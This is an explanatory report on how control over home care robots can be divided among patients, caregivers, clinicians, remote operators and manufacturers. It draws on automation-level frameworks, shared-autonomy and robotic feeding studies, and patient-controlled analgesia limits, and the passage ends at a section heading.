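# How much control patients should hold over autonomous care robots and where clinicians should oversee them

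## Care robots at home and the people who control them

A care robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts to help a person with daily living or treatment. Some only speak and remind. Others carry objects, feed people or hand out medicine. Related devices, such as insulin pumps that adjust their own flow, change a treatment from minute to minute. Using any of these at home raises the questions of which decisions belong to the patient and when a clinician must set limits, receive an alert, step in or review what happened. The answers depend on the machine, the patient and who else is in the house or connected over the internet.

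Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, live with a care robot in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article from June 2026, describes their arrangement. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Several times a day the wheeled robot, a Stretch 4 that the couple call Robbie, rolls out of a hallway to prompt him to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. The exercise prompt is a spoken yes-or-no question. If he says yes, the screen that serves as the robot's face switches to a workout video. A care protocol on the wall lists exercise instructions, reminders for meals, medicine and the evening routine, and short washing prompts that start only after he has gone into the bathroom.

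Brian can decline the workout, but O'Brien does not report whether a "no" ends the matter, makes the robot ask again ten minutes later or sends a message to his wife, Brenda. He also does not describe what happens when Brian turns down a meal or a medicine reminder. Brian can ignore any of these reminders, since they cannot physically force him to act. Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair and has disabilities of her own, relies on the robot to do what used to take her hours each day and to let her go out. She used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave Brian alone for long. Now she shops in person, and can go to a mahjong game, while the robot keeps up the routine.

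A robotics laboratory at the University of New Hampshire, led by the computer scientist Momotaz Begum, is piloting the robot with money from the US National Institute on Aging. "Piloting" here seems to mean running a trial, since O'Brien describes nobody steering Robbie remotely. He also does not say who wrote the protocol, or mention any doctor, nurse or therapist. That hardly matters for a missed workout, but the robot also reminds a man with dementia to take his medicine, possibly while his wife is out. Somebody has to decide what should happen if he refuses, or agrees and then forgets. How much weight his answer carries, given his dementia, is a harder question.

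### What home devices can do to a person

When Begum's laboratory asked older adults in memory care units what kind of robot they would like at home, many preferred something like a pet, and they commonly said Stretch looked like a coat hanger. Begum told O'Brien that its appearance turned out not to matter. How a robot can physically affect a person matters much more, because that determines how serious a mistake can be.

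Robots that talk and give reminders are the most common kind and the least able to injure someone directly. ElliQ, a swiveling tabletop companion for older people, is already sold commercially, but researchers are still learning what it is good for. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was recruiting older adults in October for a study of its reminders and wellness check-ins. In a much longer trial in China, thirty older households in Hangzhou took in two companion robots in August 2026, one that plays board games and one that chats. The three-year project plans to reach 300 to 500 homes. *和机器人做三年“室友”* (张 and 陈, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, found that the novelty was already wearing off after a month. The chatting robot was too quiet for one woman and sometimes misheard regional accents, and people who failed several times to get the answer they wanted used it less.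 Participants sign a consent agreement and may withdraw at any time, so they at least control whether the robots stay in their homes.

There are many studies of talking robots, but the evidence they provide is thin. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) found 39 studies that had put social robots into real homes, all in high-income countries, and concluded that the robots still have a limited place in home healthcare. *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, March 2026) reviewed 59 studies of robots with human-like bodies, in institutions as well as homes. Of these 59 studies, 34 had 25 participants or fewer, and 27 included people with cognitive impairment. Patients somewhat like Brian Marquis are therefore represented in the evidence, but mostly in small groups.

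Language models have improved how care robots talk more than they have expanded what the robots can do. *A Survey of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies from 2023 to 2025 of care robots and agents that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind modern chatbots. Most of the systems use the model for conversation. Fewer handle objects, and designers usually limit those to a short list of permitted actions with explicit safeguards. Most of the studies measured whether people liked the robot and could use it, but few measured health. Even a robot that only talks can do harm, for example by giving a fluent but false answer about a pill.

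Robots that fetch objects are barely on the market. Hello Robot, the Californian maker of the Stretch line, launched the Stretch 4 in May 2026 at nearly $30,000. Its typical version has a telescoping gripper that can retrieve a water bottle and hold it out while a person drinks through a straw. Helping a person drink is a feeding task and carries different risks from fetching, so it makes more sense to classify the task than the model. O'Brien describes only the prompts in the Marquis home.

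Machines that touch or feed people are mostly still in research. Companies have sold simple feeding arms for years, but arms that find a bite by camera and carry it to the mouth on their own are largely research systems. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023), in *Physically Assistive Robots*, screened 1,981 papers and kept 87 that tested a mobile robot or robot arm meant to give people with disabilities physical help. These papers concentrate on moving about, eating and housework. Dressing, bathing and managing medicines get little research although many people need help with them, and no paper in the set dealt with using the toilet or getting out of bed. Half of the papers involved no participants with disabilities. That is a serious weakness because a feeding failure can cause choking or a cut, and many intended users cannot turn away from a badly aimed fork as a healthy volunteer can.

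Devices that dispense medicine range from commercial locked pillboxes that open on a timer to experimental robots that bring the medicine to the patient. Devices that adjust treatment are established medical products. They include pain pumps, which let patients request a dose, and insulin systems, which automatically adjust delivery using readings from a glucose sensor. These devices do not look like robots, but they have more power over the body than any robot that moves around the home, and clinicians and patients have years of practice in limiting that power.

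### Humanoids with people behind them

The home robots that made news in 2026 were humanoids, which their makers sell for housework rather than care. They matter to care because they may end up providing it and because strangers control several of them.

1X, a company in Palo Alto, opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025. Its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), offered priority delivery in 2026 for $20,000 and a later subscription at $499 a month. For a chore that NEO cannot yet do, the owner schedules a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely. 1X's product page describes the expert as supervising the robot while it learns, but The Jerusalem Post reported chief executive Bernt Børnich as saying that human operators will do most of the work in the initial stage. Around August 2026, OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*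 gave December as the delivery target and noted that 1X had not specified which functions would run without human help. There is therefore little public record of NEO's use in customers' homes.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, rents humanoids by the visit. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that a pilot program at $30 an hour was open to 1,000 households. Human operators control the robots remotely. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized a cleaning booked by an MIT Technology Review reporter. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Weinzierl said the robots can already vacuum and mop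 without human help, and that Tau had completed only a couple hundred cleanings.

The overheated equipment matters to care providers because it shows that a robot controlled by a person elsewhere can fail when something goes wrong in that person's room, which the customer can't foresee. A robot that stops while mopping just stands there, but stopping may be dangerous when it is holding a spoon near someone's mouth or a frail person is leaning on its arm.

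Humanoids are also getting better at working without an operator. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reported results that the California company Figure published in September. Figure's robots completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 homes that were new to them, against 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behavior. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, which is a fair standard. A 44% failure rate is a nuisance in housework, but a rate anywhere near that would be unacceptable for lifting or feeding a person. O'Brien also objects that a two-legged robot can trip and fall on a person with limited mobility.

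### Who can hold which control

Five parties recur in these arrangements. The patient is the person whose body or daily life the robot affects. A family caregiver, like Brenda Marquis, may set up the robot, take responsibility for it or depend on it, and becomes a proxy when operating it or making decisions on the patient's behalf. A clinician has clinical oversight, meaning a health professional's responsibility for settings, alerts, interventions and review. A remote operator sees through the robot's cameras and moves its limbs. The manufacturer decides what the software permits and can change that later. 1X promises that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, so the robot a family agreed to in spring may be able to do different things by autumn. In a trial like the one in Durham, a university laboratory has a role somewhere between those of the clinician and the manufacturer.

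There are several kinds of control, and different people can hold each one, so "Who is in control?" is too coarse a question to ask five parties.

| Kind of control | What its holder decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | What the machine does next | In feeding studies that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed, users often wanted to pick the next bite |
| Choosing the method | How the machine does it | Some blind users of a guide robot wanted to choose the turn at a junction |
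| Setting limits | What the machine may not do, or may do only up to a point | A NEO owner marks no-go zones in the home |
| Stopping | Whether the action goes on | A user presses an emergency button or lets go of a guide robot's handle |
| Taking over | Who moves the machine when its own routine is not enough | A 1X employee guides NEO through an unfamiliar chore |
| Reviewing | What to change in light of past use | A nurse might look at a month of declined medicine reminders and move them to a better hour |

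Patient control is the patient's power to start, stop, steer, limit or refuse what the robot does. Patients may have less of it than the advertising suggests. According to The Jerusalem Post, the app for 1X's NEO robot lets the owner decide when an operator may take control and for which tasks, and can blur people so that the operator does not see them. These powers belong to the owner, who may not be the patient. If a daughter buys the robot for her father and keeps the app on her phone, she decides when a stranger may look into his bedroom. The manufacturer also keeps some control, since early buyers must agree to let operators see into the home so that 1X can collect training data.

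### A robot brings a glass of water

Suppose a woman with very weak arms wants a drink, and a robot with a gripper is in the room. A person or the robot has to find the glass and the woman (sensing), work out a route and a grip (planning), and then drive, grasp, lift and hold the glass to her lips (acting). Nanavati and colleagues use this division to describe how autonomous a robot is. Automation is how much of the task the machine carries out without human input.

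In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly. The woman might watch the robot's camera feed and steer the base and arm with a joystick or head movements. She makes every decision and does all the work, which may leave her too tired to enjoy the glass when it arrives.

In shared autonomy, the person gives the goal or direction and the robot handles part of the movement. To get a drink, for example, the user indicates a glass and picks one of a few grips the robot's software offers, and the arm does the rest. The user can have more control when the arm is near their face. Nanavati and colleagues describe drinking systems in which the arm approaches only while the user keeps facing it or presses on a sensor, and others in which the user controls how far the glass tilts.

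When a care robot is highly automated, a patient can say "water" and the robot does everything else. The robot might also bring her a glass at eleven without being asked, because someone else has scheduled it. It does nearly the same share of the work in both cases, but in the second the patient no longer chooses the goal and can only drink, refuse or press stop.

If an operator in another city takes over the joystick, automation is as low as when the woman steered the arm herself, but she may now only be able to ask for movements and stop them. Automation and patient control are therefore separate measures, and one school of design theory holds that both can be high at once.

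However control is shared, users in the studies reviewed by Nanavati and colleagues want to be able to stop the robot at any moment. Automatic safeguards do not fully replace that ability, because they shift responsibility for success to the robot, and some users are uncomfortable with that. "Stop" also needs a definition for each task. If a robot arm freezes while holding a tilted glass to a user's lips, the drink keeps pouring. Stopping here has to mean leveling the glass and backing away, and someone must then decide whether the robot tries again.

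## Choosing how much of each task the patient controls

For decades engineers treated automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale, assuming that the more a machine did, the less its user could decide. The best-known version is the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a technical report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and one suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts without asking. It always reports afterward at level 7, only on request at level 8 and only if its program calls for a report at level 9. At level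 10 it ignores the person.

The scale works well for a single decision. For example, a robot that fetches a tablet at eight o'clock unless the patient cancels within a minute is at level 6. The scale works badly for a whole task, because the same robot might find the box without human input and then wait for the patient's permission to open it. It also came from work with trained operators who handled objects under the sea, but a patient using a feeding arm is both the operator and the person the arm is reaching toward.

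In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four stages of a task that designers can automate to different levels: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. For a medicine robot, gathering information means reading the label and the clock, and analysis means working out whether a dose is due. Then someone decides whether to bring the dose, and the robot drives, grips and hands over the box. A sensible design might automate the reading and driving almost fully and leave the decision to the patient. To choose the levels, Parasuraman and colleagues would first consider the effects on the person, which include mental workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and loss of skill, and then reliability and the risks of a wrong action.

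The stages make a good checklist but may be a poor guide to how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agreed with a colleague that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells designers to automate a function only if that improves performance without reducing human involvement. That rule makes sense for air traffic controllers and pilots but may not suit patients. A woman who can barely lift her arms may want to be less involved in gripping a glass and more involved in choosing what is in it.

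### Control and automation as separate dimensions

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) replaced the single line between human control and automation with a separate axis for each, which gives four quadrants.

| Human control | Automation | Shneiderman's examples | A counterpart in home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Phone cameras, thermostats | The patient picks a food and the arm works out how to lift it |
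| High | Low | Cycling, playing the piano | The patient steers the arm herself to paint a picture |
| Low | High | Airbags, pacemakers | The arm stops by itself on unexpected contact |
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps | A pillbox opens on a timer |

A phone camera combines high automation with high user control. Software sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer previews the picture, can tap to move the focus and decides when to shoot. Shneiderman wants most tasks that are complex and poorly understood to end up in this quadrant, and he sketches a different pain pump for each of the four quadrants. He reserves high control with low automation for activities that people value doing themselves, such as baking or playing the piano. People do these partly to get better at them, and a machine that took over would spoil that.

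He leaves some jobs to the machine because nobody has time to intervene. Examples are airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Because their failures are so harmful, he asks for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Care robots need similar automatic responses. The feeding arm that Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues tested for *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020) stopped the moment it touched anything on its way to the user's face, faster than a person with limited movement could press a button. People can still control a response like this, but only before or after it happens, by choosing the force that triggers it or by reviewing the record of stops and adjusting it.

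A design can have too much automation or too much human control. Shneiderman counts the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of excessive automation because its user manual did not describe the automatic system involved in two fatal crashes, and pilots had no training in overriding it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple lock would prevent, which is why a self-cleaning oven keeps its door shut above 600°F.

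Shneiderman acknowledges that his framework still needs objective measures of control and automation. Without them, two assessors can put the same robot in different places on his chart and have no way to settle the disagreement. He also leaves open how to handle skills that fade when automation takes over and attention that lapses when people have little to do. At home, for example, a husband who has not fed his wife by hand for a year will be out of practice when the robot arm breaks, and a patient who must watch every forkful for a rare fault will eventually stop watching.

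The chart has another weakness for home care because several people may share control of one robot, and a high score for human control doesn't show which of them has it.

### Rating each decision

The chart describes a finished design, so a designer still needs some way of arriving at one. A workable procedure is to split the job into decisions, using the four stages as a prompt, and put five questions to each decision:

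- How bad is the worst plausible mistake?
- Can anyone undo it, and until when?
- How much time is there before it is too late to decide?
- Who knows the things that a good answer depends on?
- How much effort does it cost the patient to decide this every time?

The answers determine different parts of the design. Who knows most about a decision is the best guide to who should make it. Severity and reversibility determine how much protection the decision needs, such as a confirmation just before an action becomes irreversible or a limit that a clinician sets. If there is too little time for anyone to respond, people have to decide in advance and let the robot carry out the decision. Effort affects how often the robot should ask and which parts of the work it should take over.

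The risk of severe harm can be a reason to give the patient either less control or more. A wrong dose of a painkiller and a badly timed forkful of food can both kill, but the first risk is a reason to limit what the patient can order, while the second is a reason to let the patient make the robot wait.

The table shows a rating for the most important decision in each of five tasks. The ratings are for an adult who can make these decisions and can speak or press a button. They are judgments and could differ in another home.

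| Decision | Worst plausible mistake | Undoing it | Time available | Who knows best | Effort for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which plants to water, and how much | A dead plant or a wet floor | Mostly possible | Hours or days | The patient | Low if asked once, high if steering |
| Which bite comes next, and when | Choking | Impossible for the patient once the food is in the throat | Seconds | The patient | Low per bite, but it adds up |
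| Which medicine box to bring | The patient swallows the wrong drug | Easy until the patient swallows | Minutes | The prescriber and pharmacist | Low to check a label, high to steer |
| Whether to take an as-needed painkiller now | Overdose, or hours of needless pain | Hard after the dose | Minutes | The patient on pain, the prescriber on dose | Low |
| Whether to call for help | Nobody comes | A false alarm is easy to cancel, a missed call is not | Seconds to minutes | The patient, if conscious | Low, or impossible after a fall |

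Watering plants should be almost entirely automatic. The patient can tell the robot once that the fern needs water twice a week and the cactus hardly any. After that, steering the robot to each pot would take a lot of effort for little benefit. The only safety decision is what the robot does about a spill, since someone with a walking frame could slip on a puddle. But a patient who loves gardening may want to steer the robot with a joystick because she enjoys the watering.

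In feeding, only the patient knows whether she wants the strawberry or has finished chewing, so she should choose the food and when to take each bite. A clinician who has assessed her swallowing may need to decide beforehand which textures are safe. At the setting that gave users the most control, the arm used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked whether to spear the fruit straight down or at a tilt, and whether to present it level or tilted. The robot can decide how to spear the fruit, since the patient has no special knowledge of that. She does know which presentation angle suits her neck, but her answer will rarely change, so the robot should ask once and remember it. This cuts the questions per bite from four to two, and she is unlikely to miss the other two.

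When a robot fetches prescribed medicine, most of the danger comes when the patient swallows it. A prescriber has already decided what she should take and when, and if the robot brings the wrong box, no harm is done until she takes the medicine. Safety therefore doesn't depend on the patient steering the robot, but the medicine should be checked just before she takes it. The robot might scan the barcode and read out the name, and the patient then confirms it or says that she does not want the medicine now. If her eyesight is poor, someone else has to do the check, or the pharmacy has to pack each dose separately.

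When a patient takes a painkiller as needed, only she can feel the pain, but the prescriber knows how much of the drug is safe alongside her other medicines. The patient should therefore decide when to ask for a dose, within a hard limit that she cannot exceed through the ordinary controls. She does not need to give reasons for asking.

A missed call for help may leave a patient on the floor all night, which is much worse than the embarrassment and wasted neighbor's time of a false alarm. The patient should therefore always be able to call with one word or one press. If the robot detects a fall, it can ask whether she is all right and call automatically after a short countdown unless she cancels. This is level 6 on the old scale, and it suits a fall because silence may mean that she cannot answer. She can still decide in advance whom the robot should call first. For example, a patient who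 dreads ambulances may prefer her sister.

### Strangers at the controls

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which human controls the robot, a question Shneiderman's chart leaves out. They recruited 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, 18 of them women, and described four versions of Hello Robot's Stretch to them. The first was fully autonomous and ran the manufacturer's program, and the second learned chores from the user's demonstrations. A hired professional drove the third by remote control, and the user drove the fourth. Participants watched a short video of Stretch at work, then rated the sense of agency each version would give them, meaning the feeling of controlling actions and their consequences, by answering six questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

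Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings. Its baseline is 3.365, for the robot the user drives. The estimate falls by 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and by 1.996 if a third party is involved, as programmer or operator. If both are true, an interaction term adds back 0.980.

| Robot | Calculation | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| The user drives it | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| The user programs it | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
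| A hired professional drives it | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |
| It runs the manufacturer's program | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |

The fully autonomous robot loses 1.881 points, which puts it about as low as the robot with a professional at the joystick. Without the interaction, the two penalties would add up to 2.861 points and put its score at 0.5, below the bottom of the scale. Once an outsider was in charge, participants hardly cared whether that was a person or a company's software. Going from manual driving to automation then raises the score by only about a tenth of a point, whereas it lowers the score by 0.865 when the user is in charge.

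Trust changed this considerably. For participants who said they trusted the third party, the model adds 1.250, which raises the professionally driven robot to 2.6, the same as the robot the user has programmed. Companies whose remote operators control robots in homes therefore stand to benefit from showing who the operators are and what they can see.

The result supports Shneiderman's claim that automation need not reduce the user's control, though less strongly than the paper suggests. Yang and colleagues write that the user-programmed robot "highly preserved" the sense of agency, but 2.5 is below the midpoint of the scale. The robots' descriptions also differed in more than who wrote the program. The fully autonomous robot could start chores without a command, and users could use a controller to take over the one they had taught. These differences may explain some of the gap between 1.5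 and 2.5. The model also has nearly as many terms as there were averages to explain, so it summarizes the ratings without predicting anything new.

Participants also ranked the four robots for particular chores. They ranked the autonomous and user-programmed robots highest for watering plants and fetching the mail. More than 90% of those who stressed the low risk of these chores chose one of these two robots as their favorite. For feeding the dog or playing board games with a sick mother, participants most often preferred to drive the robot themselves, though some liked the idea of a hired operator, who would be like a pet sitter. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching their own medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

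The plant result is consistent with the procedure, but the medicine result seems to contradict it. One participant wrote of needing "agency in these decisions," a reasonable demand that the procedure meets by giving the patient the final check and the right to refuse. The survey did not include that option. Participants could choose between driving the robot themselves and several ways of leaving the job to a program or a stranger, and most had never driven one. Someone who has just had an operation may be drowsy and sore, which would make it harder to steer a robot arm around a kitchen. Some participants rated the user-driven robot lower because they doubted they could control it well.

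### Sharing the steering

A patient and a robot can also share a single movement. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, list the main ways of doing it. Control may stay fixed for each part of the task, or pass back and forth at set moments. The two may work in parallel on different things, with the person positioning the gripper while the robot manages its angle or grip. Or the system may blend their commands continuously, using a weighted sum:

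final command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

When α is 0 the person has full control, and when it is 1 the robot does. Many systems raise α automatically as the software becomes more confident about what the person wants.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) let users set α in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm toward objects with a joystick. First the researchers set α to one of five values without telling participants which. As α rose, the gripper took a shorter path and participants' sense of agency fell. Across the trials, path length and agency scores had a correlation of 0.52.

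The apparent trade-off between performance and control partly reflects experimental conditions that favored the robot. The arm's software already had the person's target, and its command always pointed straight at it. Collier and colleagues measured performance by path length, so more help from the robot was almost certain to look better. In a kitchen with six cups, the software would sometimes guess wrong, and a high α would then pull the gripper toward the wrong cup against the user's hand. Even in the experiment, some trials with a lot of assistance combined a nearly straight path with a better than neutral agency score.

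In the second part, participants set α with a dial that began each trial at 0.5. The average setting stayed at or close to 0.5 in 54% of trials, was near full automation in about 20%, and used no automation in 5%. In two-thirds of trials, participants left the dial alone once the movement had begun, perhaps because steering already took up their attention. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced people's choices. A patient given such a dial is likely to keep the default setting unless somebody sits down with her and tries out others.

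Most of these participants were young, and the researchers recruited them from a general pool. Collier and colleagues warn against applying the findings directly to disabled people, who may experience agency differently. There is also evidence that they operate robots differently. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) found differences between people with and without spinal cord injuries in measures of how they handled a robot arm, how the arm moved and how hard the task seemed.

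### Experiments with people who have paralysis

An older experiment compared manual and automatic control among people who could have used such an arm every day. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, randomly assigned ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck to use the same arm in one of the two modes. Nine of them could not grasp any of the six test objects unaided. In manual mode, participants commanded every shift and rotation of the gripper. In automatic mode, they clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it. Each person trained for one to two hours a week over three weeks.

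Automation saved work without making people happier. Participants rated the device's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem on a scale from −3 to +3. The automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19. Both scores are high, and the gap is too small to show that people prefer manual control, especially since each participant tried only one mode. The automatic group scored slightly higher on self-esteem. In the exit interviews, participants thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but were satisfied with being in charge when they drove it by hand.

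The two published accounts differ on speed. The 2010 paper describes the automatic mode as faster. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that by the end of the three weeks both groups took about the same time, though the automatic group still made significantly less effort. The manual users had improved markedly with practice, which may explain why the accounts differ. Their improvement is also a reason to be cautious about fixing a patient's level of automation on the first day, when manual control is most exhausting.

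People seemed to forgive their own mistakes more readily than the machine's. In the automatic group, satisfaction fell sharply as the number of clicks needed rose (a correlation of −0.90), while the correlation in the manual group was only −0.30. With ten people split between two groups, one or two individuals could produce this pattern. It is plausible, though, and if it is real, providers who automate a task need to make the automation very dependable before users will like it.

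Feeding is a harder test because the robot comes close to the face. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied ten power wheelchair users in their laboratory, most of them paralyzed by injuries high in the spine. Each tried a version of the arm that asked about every step and three versions that each automated one step, either picking up the food, timing the approach or presenting the bite. The researchers staged errors in some of the automated trials to see how people reacted. Eight more people with impairments watched an actor on video and answered similar questions.

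Neither group showed a statistically significant preference among the levels of autonomy, but people may still have preferences, since a study with ten participants can detect only large differences. Participants agreed that the step-by-step version took more effort than the fully autonomous arm they had used earlier in the same way, and automating one of the three steps did not noticeably reduce the effort. To reduce patients' effort, designers may therefore have to remove most of the questions at once.

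The degree of impairment mattered more. The six people with the least movement rated the robot significantly higher on control, effort and usefulness than the four who could move more. Their ratings were higher across all versions, and the effect of autonomy level did not differ significantly between the groups, so the data do not show that people with severe paralysis want more automation. People who depend on someone else for every bite may value any robot that feeds them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that those with more movement expected more of the robot.

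Opinions varied a lot, even among people with similar injuries. One man with a very high spinal injury wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed, which he wanted to control himself. Another participant wanted the robot to work automatically until something went wrong, then ask him how to proceed. Dividing a task into decisions accommodates both preferences, which a ten-point scale could not capture.

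Full manual control was too slow to be a realistic option for feeding. One participant, who had access to a robot arm with no automatic features, estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to bring a single piece of fruit to his mouth with it. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half. Even the study's "low autonomy" version planned and carried out its own movements, so the finding that people did not want more autonomy applies only to robots that already do most of the physical work.

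Participants also said that, on average, they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth about 25% of the time. These figures are unsuitable as a safety standard because the errors were deliberate, the robot recovered from each on its next try, and an operator sat close by, ready to stop it. The answers show that people will put up with a clumsy robot if it lets them eat on their own, but they give little indication of how many dangerous failures people would accept.

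### Feeling in control and having control

More recent research tries to reduce effort by having the robot respond to what people do anyway. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) analyzed comments from users of two such feeding systems. In one, the user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone that pick up chewing, talking and head movements, and the arm waits until the person seems ready. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two with them compared this system with an arm that waited for an open mouth and one that ran on a fixed timer.

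Most comments about control were favorable. One participant with an impairment said of the robot, "it stopped when I wanted to." Users could eat and talk without managing the arm, but they lost this advantage when the sensors missed a cue. One person had to stay alert because the system sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing. A few participants preferred the open-mouth signal because it was deliberate. One person sorted the comments, and some team members had helped build the systems, so the analysis is better at explaining why people might like this kind of control than at showing how many would.

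The second system monitors the face for signs of discomfort and adjusts the arm's speed and how close it comes. None of the 26 people who tried it had motor impairments. One of them felt able to stop the arm by reacting to it. That could be dangerous, because a system that slows down when someone frowns does not give them a stop control, and a person who thinks it does may not reach for the real one in time. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers could combine facial cues with an explicit safety override.

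A well-timed robot can give patients a sense of agency even when they have no way to stop it. An assessor can test whether patients actually have control by asking them to halt the arm or refuse a bite and watching what happens. Both the feeling and the control are worth having. Collier and colleagues note that people who feel no agency over a device may misuse or abandon it, while *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) points to heavy mental workload as another cause of abandonment. Patients may therefore stop using a robot because it leaves them too little to do or because it demands too much.

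Asking patients about their lasting preferences can give them influence without constant effort. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways of collecting three such preferences from people with paralysis: how fast the robot moves, how often it announces what it is doing and how far away it stays. The task was preparing a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The researchers left out feeding and direct handovers, and a hidden operator controlled the arm so that clumsy gripping would not affect the answers. The answers therefore reflect what people would like from a robot that works perfectly. Real robots fumble, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that people's liking for automation may drop quickly when they do.

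Designers should therefore measure performance and preference separately. They should test performance first, to rule out any arrangement that is too slow, too tiring or too dangerous for the particular patient. The patient should then choose among the rest, even if she picks one that takes a few minutes longer. Before choosing, she needs to have tried them on an ordinary day, with the usual mistakes. She should also be able to choose one arrangement for breakfast and another for supper, when she is more tired.

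## Setting safe limits, as in patient-controlled pain relief

Since the 1970s, hospitals have used patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) to let patients decide when to take a painkiller. The patient holds a button connected to a computerized pump, and each press sends a small dose into a vein, within limits a clinician has set. The drug is usually an opioid such as morphine, which relieves pain but also slows breathing, and too much can stop it. PCA is a well-documented case of a machine that acts on a patient's request up to a hard limit.

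### What the clinician sets and what the patient decides

The clinician chooses the drug and usually starts with titration, giving small injections a few minutes apart until the pain eases. *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain* (Motamed, 2022) describes the aim as an "analgesic corridor", a range below which the drug does not relieve the pain and above which side effects set in. People's morphine needs vary widely, so the patient then takes over and stays in the corridor by pressing a button for another dose when the pain returns.

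The clinician programs the pump before giving the patient the button, setting the demand dose, which is the amount one press delivers, and the lockout interval, which is the minimum time before the pump will deliver another dose. Many pumps also have a cumulative limit, which caps the total delivered over one to four hours. Some patients also get a background infusion, a steady flow that continues whether or not they press. The patient decides only whether and when to press.

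The lockout exists because an injected opioid takes several minutes to work, and someone in pain would otherwise press again before feeling the first dose. Motamed reports that the drug's concentration peaks around six minutes after an injection, and lists 1 mg with a lockout of five to ten minutes as the setting for morphine. Ocay, Otis and colleagues (2018), in *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents*, object that the effect of opioids peaks later, after seven to 15 minutes, so the common six-minute lockout lets a patient take a second dose before the first has reached full strength. In theory ten minutes would be safer, but they cite earlier studies in which lockout length made little or no difference to pain relief or side effects, perhaps because few patients press at every opportunity.

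The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not dosing advice. Suppose a pump delivers 1 mg per press, with a lockout of eight minutes and a limit of 20 mg in any four hours. If a patient presses at minute 0 and every eight minutes afterward, the lockout alone would allow her 30 doses, or 30 mg, in the first four hours. The cumulative limit stops her after the 20th dose, at minute 152.

| Minute | Result of pressing | Total in the past four hours |
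|---|---|---|
| 0 | First dose | 1 mg |
| 8 | Second dose | 2 mg |
| 152 | 20th dose | 20 mg |
| 160 | No dose, because she has reached the limit | 20 mg |
| 240 | A new dose, because the first no longer counts | 20 mg |

After the 20th dose she has to wait 88 minutes. The limit applies to any four-hour period. If the pump instead reset its count every four hours, she could take 20 doses between minutes 80 and 232 and start again at minute 240. She would then get 30 mg within four hours, the same as with no cumulative limit. Anyone who writes a cap for a machine has to specify whether the count is rolling or resets at fixed intervals.

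Over a full day, the lockout alone would allow 180 mg, and the cumulative limit would allow 120 mg. Some patients would be in danger at much lower doses. Ocay and colleagues note that no reliable method predicts how much opioid a patient needs. A limit low enough for the most sensitive patient would leave many others in pain, so clinicians set it higher and rely on another safeguard to stop the doses when a patient is getting too much.

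### A brake that works only if the patient presses

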